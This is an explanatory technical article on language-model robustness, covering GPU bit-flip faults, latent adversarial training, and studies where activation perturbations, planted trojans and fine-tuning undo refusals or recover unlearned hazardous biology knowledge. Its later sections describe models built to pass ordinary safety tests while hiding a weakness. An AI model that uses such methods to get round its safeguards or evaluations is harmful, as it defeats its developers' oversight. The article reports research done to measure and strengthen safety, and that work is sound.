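*0 01110 0000000000*

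The exponent bits encode 14, and the format subtracts 15 to give an exponent of −1. The fraction bits represent exactly 1, so the value is 1 × 2⁻¹ = 0.5.

Flipping the lowest fraction bit turns the 1 into 1 + 1/1,024, and the value becomes about 0.5005. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The first flip changes the number by a tenth of a percent, while the second multiplies it by 65,536. Other formats give different results:

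| Format | Exponent bits | 0.5 after flipping the lowest fraction bit | 0.5 after flipping the highest exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.5039 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float32 | 8 | 0.50000006 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Most weights in a trained model are well below 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit makes them enormously larger. In numbers of 2 or more, that bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the number tiny.

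Many developers also quantise their models, which means storing the weights as small whole numbers to save memory. If an 8-bit whole number covers the range from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/128, the worst possible bit flip turns 0.5 into −0.5.

### How the error spreads

A layer calculates each new number for a token by multiplying the numbers in the token's list by weights and adding up the results, using the same weights for every token. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced how errors spread through these calculations in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. A corrupted weight puts one wrong number into every token's list, and the next multiplication spreads the error to all the numbers in all the lists. A corrupted activation affects only one token's list at first, and reaches other tokens when a later step combines information between them. In the case they traced,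 a normalisation step, which rescales each list to a standard size, masked the activation error before it reached other tokens.

In the notation *g(f(x) + δ)*, the corrupted activation is a δ with 32,767.5 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

A wrong weight also lasts longer, affecting every token the model produces until someone reloads the weights, whereas a wrong activation may be gone after one token. An activation error can still affect later tokens if it enters the KV cache, where the model keeps some intermediate results for reuse. It may also change the token the model picks, and the model then continues from the wrong text. In one maths problem, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus in the second step, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer.

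### Crashes and silent errors

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into individual GPU instructions. Their tool, based on NVIDIA's NVBitFI, runs the model on a real GPU and flips a bit in a register that an instruction uses. They tested six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. The six tasks included sentence completion, summarisation and school maths. In the main experiment, they ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight random flips in each run.

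With one flip, an average of 78.3% of runs were unaffected. The other 21.7% either crashed or finished with at least one changed token and no warning. Engineers call the second outcome silent data corruption. With eight flips, the affected share rose to 85.6%, almost exactly what would be expected if each flip acted independently (1 − 0.783⁸ ≈ 0.86).

Most of the affected runs crashed. In a further 3,000 single-flip runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions. If that is the total for all six models, about 1% of runs were silently wrong and roughly 20% crashed. Many GPU instructions calculate memory addresses, and a flip there can produce an illegal address, which stops the program. Of the 200 silent corruptions, 89% came from wrong numbers, including one that jumped from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11% came from wrong addresses that were still legal.

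For a chatbot, a crash is usually the better outcome, because the operator knows about it and can run the request again.

Sun and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model directly, without touching addresses, so their experiments have no category for crashes. They made more than 13 million injections, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, maths, translation, summarisation and question answering. They used three fault models: one flipped bit in an activation, two flipped bits in an activation, and two flipped bits in a weight. They left out single flips in weights because error-correcting memory would repair them.

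Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to fault-free runs. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5 with a corrupted weight on maths problems. These figures measure lost performance, which differs from the share of runs affected because a fault can change an answer's wording and leave it correct. Chai and colleagues would count the new wording as silent corruption, while Sun and colleagues would count a correct maths answer as unaffected.

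In the maths results, corrupted weights turned up to 13% of outputs into repeated or meaningless text, while corrupted activations did so in about 1% at most. Most of the other wrong outputs read normally, so a user would find the mistakes harder to notice.

### Which bits and layers matter

The studies agree that flipping the highest exponent bit is especially likely to corrupt a model's output. Sun and colleagues found that this bit accounted for more wrong answers than any other, and that flips confined to the fraction never produced meaningless text. In the 32-bit registers that Chai and colleagues tested, flipping the highest exponent bit caused silent corruption in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. The crash rate depended much less on the bit's position.

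For this reason, float16 was the most robust floating-point format in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, and bfloat16 was the least. Float32 has the same range as bfloat16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit its highest exponent bit, because that bit is one of 32 instead of one of 16. Models quantised to 4 or 8 bits kept nearly all their performance.

Studies agree less about which layers are most vulnerable. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single bit flips into models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google on 13 tasks. Errors in the last three or four layers did the most damage, probably because there were few later steps to dampen them. Within the last layer, the most vulnerable step was the down-projection, which compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Errors there reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on yes-or-no questions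 from 84% to about 77%.

Chai and colleagues found that the most vulnerable component was the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. But in Llama 3.2 3B the first layer was also a weak point, with an error rate of nearly 30%. The two teams used different models, fault models and measures, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference. An engineer who wants to protect only the critical layers should probably measure how vulnerable each layer is in the model being protected.

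### Safety mechanisms for a running model

Error-correcting memory repairs many bit flips in stored data. Likhopoy and colleagues report that error correction or parity bits protect the memory in their car chip, but the logic often needs software checks. The mechanisms for language models resemble those in cars.

The simplest check is a range limit. Engineers run the model on ordinary text, record the highest and lowest activations in each layer, and later clip any value outside that range. If a layer's activations normally stay between −20 and 20, the limit changes 32,768 to 20 and leaves 0.5005 unchanged. Because these limits come only from observation, an unusual text could exceed them without any fault. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a subtler check that compares activations with their usual distribution and can catch smaller drifts. *RangeGuard* (2026) proposes correcting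 errors approximately, within a bound, instead of restoring the exact value.

8-bit integers have a built-in range limit. Huang and colleagues switched Phi's down-projections from float16 to 8-bit integers. On school science questions, accuracy with a fault rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without one fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. With these accuracies, the switch would raise average accuracy only if more than 39% of runs contained a fault, and real faults are far rarer. Using 8-bit integers makes more sense for developers who already do so to save memory.

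Another mechanism checks the arithmetic itself. Suppose that two tokens have the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1), and that a layer multiplies each list by the weights 2 and 1. The results are 4 and 7, which add up to 11. The software can also add the lists first, giving (4, 3), and apply the same weights:

*4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11*.

If a flip changes the 7 to a 3, the totals no longer match. But if the weight 2 had already become 6 in memory, both totals would be 27 and the check would pass. Huang and colleagues apply this checksum only to the kinds of multiplication they found most fragile. They also propose generating the first token twice and starting again if the two copies differ, because an error in the first token can make the whole answer go wrong.

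*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-test like the one in Samsung's car chip, with a fixed text as the test input. The test runs after each answer is generated, before the user sees the answer. If the result doesn't match the stored reference, the system repairs the corrupted weights from a small amount of spare data, which is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. According to the paper, the method also covers errors in arithmetic. But if a bit flip corrupts one activation while the model is answering, the error may be gone by the time the test runs.

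| Mechanism | Benefit | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on selected multiplications | Prevents 80–90% of the accuracy loss | 31–32% of the work of checking every multiplication | Huang and colleagues |
| First token generated twice | Detects 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy | 3.4% longer wait for the first token | Huang and colleagues |
| Fixed test text of 200 tokens | Detects 91–99.8% of single flips in weights | 1–7.7% more running time | Tahmasivand and colleagues |
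| Monitor that triggers a retry | Suppresses up to 95% of silent corruptions | 4.1% overhead on average | *LLMs in Cloud* |

The benefits are not directly comparable because each is a percentage of a different quantity. They also do not measure diagnostic coverage, because they do not weight faults by frequency. The checksums' computational overhead is an estimate from counting operations, while the self-test's overhead comes from timing real runs.

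Recovery matters even more during training, because a corrupted calculation can change the weights permanently. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) looked for suspicious updates to the weights and recomputed the latest training step when they found one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

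### Harmful answers and the worst case

These studies mostly measure whether answers are correct or whether the text changed. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not examining what fraction of the changes does harm, but it measures harm as failure at the task, not as dangerous content. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) also goes beyond accuracy by classifying the kinds of false or broken text that faults produce.

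Neither accuracy nor text quality measures whether a model would still refuse a dangerous request. A maths test contains nothing to refuse, so a bit flip that disabled refusals but left arithmetic intact would not affect the score. One of the models Sun and colleagues tested was a community-made version labelled "uncensored" and "abliterated", meaning that someone had already removed its refusals. It could still be used to test how faults affect translation quality, but not whether they weaken refusals.

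Sun and colleagues report that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, improved considerably after errors in activations. A higher average score can hide individual answers that became much worse.

Random flips are also a poor way to find the worst case. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, in which about three in every 10,000 bits flipped at random. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 its ability to predict text collapsed. Replaying the flips one at a time traced some of these collapses to a single bit. Sun and colleagues found that 8-bit weights were almost immune to random faults on average, which does not rule out a few disastrous bits.

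In a larger model, such bits would be very hard to find by chance. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them were disastrous. Sun and colleagues made 13 million random flips across all their experiments, and that many flips would have about a 1% chance of hitting one of the 100. An attacker would search for those bits instead, and Tahmasivand and colleagues cite studies in which flipping chosen bits weakened a model's safeguards.

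There is a separate dispute over whether anyone could carry out such an attack in practice. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* examines bit flips in a part of the KV cache that several users' requests share. The researchers reported the weakness and a proposed fix to the maintainers of vLLM, a program for running language models. The maintainers declined the fix because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

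## Bounded perturbation of activations in training and testing

Because random bit flips seldom reveal a language model's worst behaviour, AI safety researchers often search for the perturbation to its activations that does the most damage within a set limit. Some then train the model to withstand it, while others use it to test how robust earlier safety training is.

### Training a model on its worst perturbations

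In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it to respond correctly to them. Latent adversarial training does the same with activations, also called latents. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), Kumari, Singh and colleagues used the name for a way of training image classifiers, after finding that classifiers trained to withstand altered images were still easy to disturb through their middle layers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues applied the method to larger language models and to failures that developers have not identified.

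Their method solves one problem inside another:

*min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε*.

Here *xᵢ* is a training example and *yᵢ* is its desired output. As before, *f* is the part of the network below the cut and *g* is the part above it. The loss *L* measures how far the network's output is from *yᵢ*, and θ stands for the network's weights.

The software runs the example as far as the cut and calculates which small change to the activations would raise the loss fastest. It repeats this step several times, adding each change to the total change δ and scaling δ back whenever it exceeds the limit ε, a method called projected gradient descent. The software then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss before moving on to the next examples.

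The limit can apply to the change in each activation separately or to the length of the whole list of changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a list of 4,096 activations, a length limit of 6 allows a change of 6 in one activation or about 0.09 in every activation.

Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the unperturbed batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant parts of the activation space. To test whether the search is needed, they train other copies of the model on random perturbations of the same size. Kumari and colleagues had made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Their classifier labelled 47.0% of attacked images correctly after further training with random noise, 47.1% after further training on attacked images, and 53.8% after latent adversarial training.

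The perturbation δ stands in for the effects of unfamiliar inputs, so none of this assumes an attacker inside the network. Casper and colleagues add that, for someone with access to the activations, attacking them would be a form of fine-tuning, or further training. The role of δ is similar to that of the corrupted variables in Voas's propagation analysis, which represent wrong data from any cause.

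### Results on three tasks

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three models, then trained each further on clean data. They compared activation perturbations found by search with random ones and with perturbations of the inputs. For text, they perturbed the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that first replace the tokens.

| Task | Model | Layer perturbed | Compared with perturbing inputs |
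|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | ResNet-50 | After the convolutional layers | 68% greater gain against 18 unfamiliar attacks; 68% and 1.5% greater for two kinds of trojan |
| Recognising text about injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | 1.1% greater gain against attacks written by people; 1.0% greater for trojans |
| Generating text | Llama 2 7B chat | 4 of 32 | As good or better at forgetting undesirable text; mixed for trojans |

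The percentages compare trade-offs between performance on ordinary data and robustness. Each method produced many of these trade-offs because the team trained the model with different values of ε and tested it at several points during each run.

The text generator had eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsensical sentence. Perturbing activations removed them better than perturbing embeddings with one clean training dataset but worse with another, although the trojans were identical. In some runs, all three methods made the model more likely to produce the planted sentences.

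Casper and colleagues could see this happen because they had planted the trojans themselves. A developer who doesn't know the keyword cannot check whether training has weakened or strengthened the trojan, and cannot choose the ε that best removes it. The researchers also chose the layer by comparing ordinary performance and robustness. They therefore got their best results with good settings that a developer facing an unknown failure would have to find some other way.

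Later versions often choose the perturbation to produce a particular kind of bad output. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses targeted *Latent Adversarial Training* as a baseline, in which the perturbation is chosen to make a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire instead of harmful requests. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a version that is meant to use fewer computing resources than retraining all the weights.

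### What unreachable activations can prove

An activation is reachable if some real input produces it. Casper and colleagues note that inputs generally cannot produce every possible state of a layer, so a search over activations includes unreachable ones. They call this a relaxation of the search over inputs, meaning that it replaces a hard search with an easier one over a larger set.

A relaxation can prove safety. If a set contains every reachable activation, and no activation in the set causes a failure, then no input causes one. A failure found in the set does not prove that some input causes a failure, because the activation responsible may be unreachable.

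Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1. Its first layer computes two activations, *x* and 1 − *x*, and the next layer raises an alarm if their sum exceeds 1.5. Since the sum is always 1, no input can set off the alarm. Suppose a tester doesn't know this and tries only *x* = 0, 0.5 and 1, changing each activation by up to ε:

| ε | Inputs whose activations the test covers | Highest sum | Alarm |
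|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.9 to 1 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.25 | All | 1.5 | No |
| 0.3 | All | 1.6 | Yes |

At ε = 0.1, the test misses inputs such as 0.25, whose activations are (0.25, 0.75). If a defect set off the alarm only for those inputs, the tester would not find it. At ε = 0.25, the perturbations cover every reachable activation, and the highest sum is exactly 1.5, which is not enough to set off the alarm. By trying only three inputs, the tester has proved that no input sets it off. At ε = 0.3, the alarm goes off for activations such as (0.8, 0.8), which no input can produce.

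With these three test inputs, 0.25 is the only value of ε that gives a proof. With five evenly spaced inputs, any ε from 0.125 to 0.25 would work. But the number of tests grows quickly with the number of network inputs. A network with 20 independent inputs, each tested at three values, would require 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

Clipping does not prevent the false alarm. Each activation in the toy network ranges from 0 to 1, so 0.8 is a normal value for either one. The pair is impossible because the two must add up to 1, and clipping each activation separately does not enforce that.

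*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering a text model, by adding or removing a chosen direction in its activations, almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. The proof ignores the rounding of stored numbers, though experiments on a model quantised to 4 bits gave similar results. An unreachable state may still be extremely close to a reachable one, in which case the rest of the network would probably produce similar outputs from both. A tester therefore needs to know how far a perturbed state is from the nearest reachable one, a question the paper leaves for future work.

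Testers also have no practical way to check that perturbing a language model's activations around a few thousand prompts covers the activations of every other prompt. Casper and colleagues suggest that the relaxation may help provide stronger assurances in high-stakes uses, but their experiments measure improvements in robustness and do not attempt a proof.

### Choosing the limit and the layer

To tie ε to real inputs, Kumari and colleagues altered images to fool the classifier, measured how much this changed the activations at the chosen layer, and set ε in proportion to the average of the largest changes. This keeps the perturbations to a realistic size, but not necessarily in a realistic direction, as (0.8, 0.8) illustrates. The method also relies on attacks that the researchers already know, some of which will change activations by more than the average.

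Casper and colleagues found ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation, hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. They tried allowing larger changes to activations that normally vary more, but this made no clear difference. Results also depended on which layer they perturbed, and layer 3 worked best in DeBERTa. To compare layers fairly, they set ε as a fixed proportion of the activations' length.

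Other researchers use a fixed limit on the perturbation's length. The baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* sets this limit to 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, with 16 search steps. If activations had a length of 60 at one layer and 12 at another (invented figures), the same limit would allow a change of 10% at the first and 50% at the second.

A small limit ε on the perturbation may exclude important activation states, while a large one may produce failures that have little relevance to real use. Training with either limit can still be useful, since a developer can measure whether the model improves against real attacks. The choice of ε matters more when the perturbation is itself the test, because ε then partly determines whether the model passes.

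### Random perturbations as large as the activations

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested whether disturbing a model's activations would make it answer harmful requests. Their method, the Activation Steering Attack, in its basic form adds random noise at one layer each time the model produces a token. They applied it to 12 open models, trying every layer in turn on 100 requests, and used another language model to judge the answers.

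These are their results for five models with safety training:

| Model | Harmful answers without noise | With noise at the most vulnerable layer | With noise at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column counts a request as a success if noise at any layer produced a harmful answer, so an attack on a 32-layer model has 32 chances to succeed. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. Successes in these models tended to occur on the same requests at several layers, which reduces but does not remove this effect. The column is relevant to an attacker who can try every layer. The figure for a single layer is easier to interpret when comparing models,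 although picking the worst layer after seeing the results also raises it.

The noise that Gu and colleagues add is as large as the activations it disturbs, although they describe the perturbations as small. To avoid meaningless output, they rescale the noise to have the same average and spread as the activations, and two vectors with the same number of entries, average and spread also have the same length. The experiment shows that refusals can fail under heavy disturbance while the model still writes coherent text, but not that these models are close to complying with harmful requests in normal use.

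The team collected 4,862 successful cases into a benchmark and trained models on 60% of them while adding similar noise to the vulnerable layers. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability. On the remaining cases, the average success rate around the most vulnerable layer fell from 57% to 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 29% to 9% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on school maths fell by one to four percentage points in these three models. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so the improvement may not extend to perturbations found by search.

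### Models built to pass ordinary tests

A much smaller perturbation in the right direction can expose a weakness. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models with such a weakness to see which tests would find it. They trained altered versions of three small models to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use but comply when a particular vector was added at a middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation there.

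The altered models passed the ordinary tests about as well as the originals. On 60 direct harmful requests, they complied no more often than the originals. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations without changing them, also could not distinguish the two versions. On 15 jailbreak prompts, the altered Llama complied more often than its original, but the altered Gemma complied less often.

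Jiang and colleagues then searched for harmful perturbations within the same 6% limit, without giving the search the vector they had used in training. They ran it on 100 requests and compared it with random perturbations under the same limit:

| Model | Original, after search | Altered, after search | Altered, random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 1% |
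| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 7% |

The random control distinguishes a weakness in particular directions from a general sensitivity to noise. It also confirms that a tester using only random perturbations would have missed the problem in Gemma and Llama. The original Qwen is harder to assess because the search succeeded on nearly half the requests even though no one had planted a weakness.

A test at the wrong layer could also miss the weakness. Adding a fixed harmful direction at 6% strength made the altered Gemma comply with 96% of 24 requests at layer 13, where its builders had planted the weakness, but had no such effect at any other tested layer. In the Llama and Qwen models, it worked across three or four neighbouring layers.

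To compare models, Jiang and colleagues propose a Latent Vulnerability Score, which divides the drop in an answer's harmlessness by the logarithm of one plus the perturbation's length. At the layer with the planted weakness, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, because an openly harmful model has almost no harmlessness left to lose and so scores close to zero.

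These experiments show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still be easy to disrupt by perturbing its activations. They don't show how common such models are or that a user could exploit the weakness with text, although a search over prompts succeeded more often against the altered Llama than against the original model.

Jiang and colleagues also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on 60 requests each. The search produced harmful answers to 2% of requests in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and to none in a version of Llama 3 8B hardened against misuse. In Qwen2.5 7B, it produced harmful answers to 23% of requests, compared with 15% for random perturbations, but this difference could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence of a weakness in Qwen when a fixed direction was used, which produced harmful answers to 16 requests, compared with 8 for a random direction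 of the same length.

The fifth model, Dolphin, is a version of Llama with its safety training removed. It complied with 73% of the requests without perturbation and 87% under random perturbations, so its 92% compliance under attack is less alarming than it would be alone.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much ε matters. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the model answered 15% of harmful requests without a perturbation and 13% with a random one at 6% of the activations' length. Gu and colleagues used noise at 100% of the activations' length, and the rate rose from 11% to 43% at the most vulnerable layer. The studies used different requests, judges and methods of adding the perturbation, so size is probably not the only reason for the difference. Still, a report that a model "withstands random perturbations" means little unless it states the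 limit on their size.

### When a search finds nothing

In the toy network, the tester can calculate the highest sum that any perturbation within the limit can produce, which is 1 + 2ε. But in a language model, gradient search follows the loss uphill from a starting point and may stop before reaching the worst perturbation.

On the altered Gemma, the search got harmful answers to 54% of 100 requests, although a perturbation within the same limit was known to work far more often. The vector used to build the model had raised the compliance rate on those requests by about 92 percentage points, according to a smaller judging model. The search had only 16 steps, and it targeted an agreeable opening phrase, which does not guarantee a harmful answer.

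Gu and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that uses gradients. At the most vulnerable layer, it raised the success rate from 41% to 82% for the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B. But for the version without safety training, random noise did slightly better, with 69% against 64%. Testers can avoid underestimating a model's vulnerability by running several kinds of search and reporting the most damaging result.

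A model can also withstand the perturbations used in its training but fail under another kind. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on perturbations at layer 4, then removed the direction most closely associated with refusal from its activations. The model then refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a version trained on perturbed embeddings. The difference between the first two figures could be chance, but training on layer 4 perturbations clearly gave less protection here than training on perturbed embeddings. The layer 4 training had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests into fewer directions, which may have made refusal easier to remove.

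The hardened Llama produced no harmful answers in 60 searches. If these were a random sample, the calculation used for injected faults in car chips would give 95% confidence that this search succeeds on fewer than 5% of similar requests. A longer search, or one at a different layer or with a larger ε, could still succeed on many of them.

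## Tampering tests as estimates of what prompts could do

The perturbation studies above measure what a model does when someone changes its activations, but most people who misuse a chatbot can only write prompts. Che and colleagues asked whether tampering attacks, which change activations or weights, can indicate the harm that prompts could cause, including prompts no one has thought of yet. They draw on the safety engineering principle that engineers should test safety-critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use.

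### Safety factors

Che and colleagues cite *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) for this principle. The paper compares how engineers and toxicologists use safety factors to avoid failure. A safety factor is usually the ratio of the largest load a structure can bear without failing in a particular way to the load it will face. If the heaviest load on a bridge will be 100 tonnes and the engineers choose a factor of 2, they design the bridge to carry 200 tonnes.

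*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists what a structure's extra strength protects against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but they can't easily do this for the other three, because a calculation cannot account for the chance that it is wrong.

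Engineers may also apply separate factors to load and strength. In the version described by Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, they start with a high estimate of the load, such as one that 95% of loads stay below, and a low estimate of the strength. They then multiply the load by one factor and divide the strength by the other. With a load of 100 tonnes, a strength of 240 tonnes and factors of 1.5 and 1.2 (all invented), the design passes because

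*100 × 1.5 ≤ 240 ÷ 1.2*, or 150 ≤ 200.

These rules are for design, but similar reasoning applies to tests. If a bridge carries 200 tonnes without damage, it should also carry 100. This assumes a smaller load is never more dangerous than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell identify the same assumption, which they call monotonicity, in rules for safe doses of chemicals.

The two loads also have to be of the same kind. A bridge that holds 200 tonnes of parked lorries could still fail in a gale. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against one type of failure, so a structure may need one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue.

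### Load and strength in a network

For a language model, the obvious counterpart of load is the attack, and that of strength is the model's resistance to it. One could define the safety factor as the length of the smallest activation perturbation that produces a harmful answer, divided by the length of the largest activation change a prompt can cause. But measuring that change requires a baseline, and it isn't clear what the baseline should be when a new prompt replaces the whole text.

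Length is also a poor measure of load. Jiang and colleagues found that perturbations of the same length can have very different effects. For fine-tuning, one could count training steps, but there is no way to convert them into an equivalent number of words in a prompt.

Raising the limit ε on a perturbation satisfies monotonicity in one respect, because the larger set includes every perturbation in the smaller one and so the worst result cannot get better. This guarantees something about prompts only if the set also includes every activation that prompts can produce, as the relaxation argument requires.

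Toxicology may be a closer parallel than bridge-building, because its safety factor has to cover the difference between the animals tested and the people protected. Toxicologists find the highest dose that has no observed harmful effect on animals, then commonly divide it by 10 for the difference between species and by another 10 for especially sensitive people. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the limit for humans would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Clausen and Cantwell point out that a factor of 10 may be too small if humans are much more sensitive to a substance than rats.

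An evaluator who wants to use tampering results to estimate the effect of prompts faces the same problem. Tampering and prompting are different kinds of attack, so someone has to try both on the same models and compare the results.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues made this comparison with models trained to forget hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of the model during training with each method, and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. The original Llama answered 70% correctly, and random guessing would give about 25%.

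A model could score 25% because it had lost all its abilities, so Che and colleagues also calculated an unlearning score. They subtracted the loss of general ability from the fall in biology accuracy, then divided by the fall that would bring the model down to random guessing. The best method was representation rerouting, which trains a model to represent hazardous topics in unrelated directions in its activations. It reduced biology accuracy by 44 percentage points and general ability by about one:

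*(0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96*.

A perfect score would be 1. Two of the eight methods scored below 0.2, mainly because their models struggled to write fluent text.

Five of the attacks used prompts. Two used gradients to find effective strings of tokens, and a third searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability. In the fourth, another language model wrote and revised the text. The fifth was a manually written introduction announcing an answer key checked by experts.

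The other six were tampering attacks. Two added a perturbation of limited length to the activations, either at the embeddings or at layer 5, and only for the tokens of a fixed instruction that preceded each question. The other four changed the weights:

- pruning, which removed the 15% of weights judged least important
- fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
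- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead

Each attack had to work across all the questions, so it could not simply push the model towards the right answer to one of them. These are the results for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
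| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored most of the lost accuracy in all of these models except the one trained with Tamper Attack Resistance, which was one of the two that had trouble writing fluently. On the original model, which had lost no accuracy, the best prompt did slightly better than tampering.

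For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step is very unlikely to teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model. If the training had taught the model the answers again, as fine-tuning on biology papers could in principle, the result would have little bearing on what a prompt could recover.

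To see whether the attacks exploited similar weaknesses, Che and colleagues compared how much each attack raised each model's accuracy. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, compared with the roughly 27% expected if the eleven attacks had been unrelated and had varied equally. The attacks therefore overlap, but 89% may exaggerate how much. Che and colleagues don't report rescaling the attacks to vary equally, and without it, attacks with large effects, such as fine-tuning, would dominate the result.

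### High estimates from fine-tuning, correlations from activations

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues call the fine-tuning result a conservative estimate. An evaluator who used it as an upper limit on these prompt attacks would have underestimated them on only one model.

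They do not claim this for attacks on activations, but they report that models vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. They found the same correlation for pruning and for fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

A correlation and an upper limit are useful for different things. Suppose that three models gain the following numbers of percentage points under attack (all invented):

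| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Activation perturbation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 40 | 45 | 40 |

The activation results rank the models correctly but greatly understate what prompts can do. The fine-tuning results never understate this, but they don't identify C as the model most vulnerable to prompts. An evaluator could multiply the activation results by five to estimate the effect of prompts, but would need earlier tests to find this factor, and it might not hold for a new model.

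In the real experiments, the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Tampering attacks generally correlated less strongly and less consistently, both with prompt attacks and with one another. Fine-tuning on biology was the most effective kind of tampering. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, perturbing activations was closer to the prompt attacks than the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology were to each other. This similarity may explain why activation attacks are useful for prediction, but it gives no reason to expect them to set an upper limit on what prompts could do.

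Activation attacks also took fairly little computation. Each needed 600 runs through the model and 600 gradient calculations, while the best-known gradient-guided prompt attack needed 5,120 to 25,600 runs and up to 50 gradient calculations.

The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because some of the models are closely related versions saved from the same training run. If the models were independent, the result would give 95% confidence that fine-tuning is a high enough estimate for about 93% of similar models. If each of the eight methods is counted only once, even a perfect record would support only 69% at the same confidence level.

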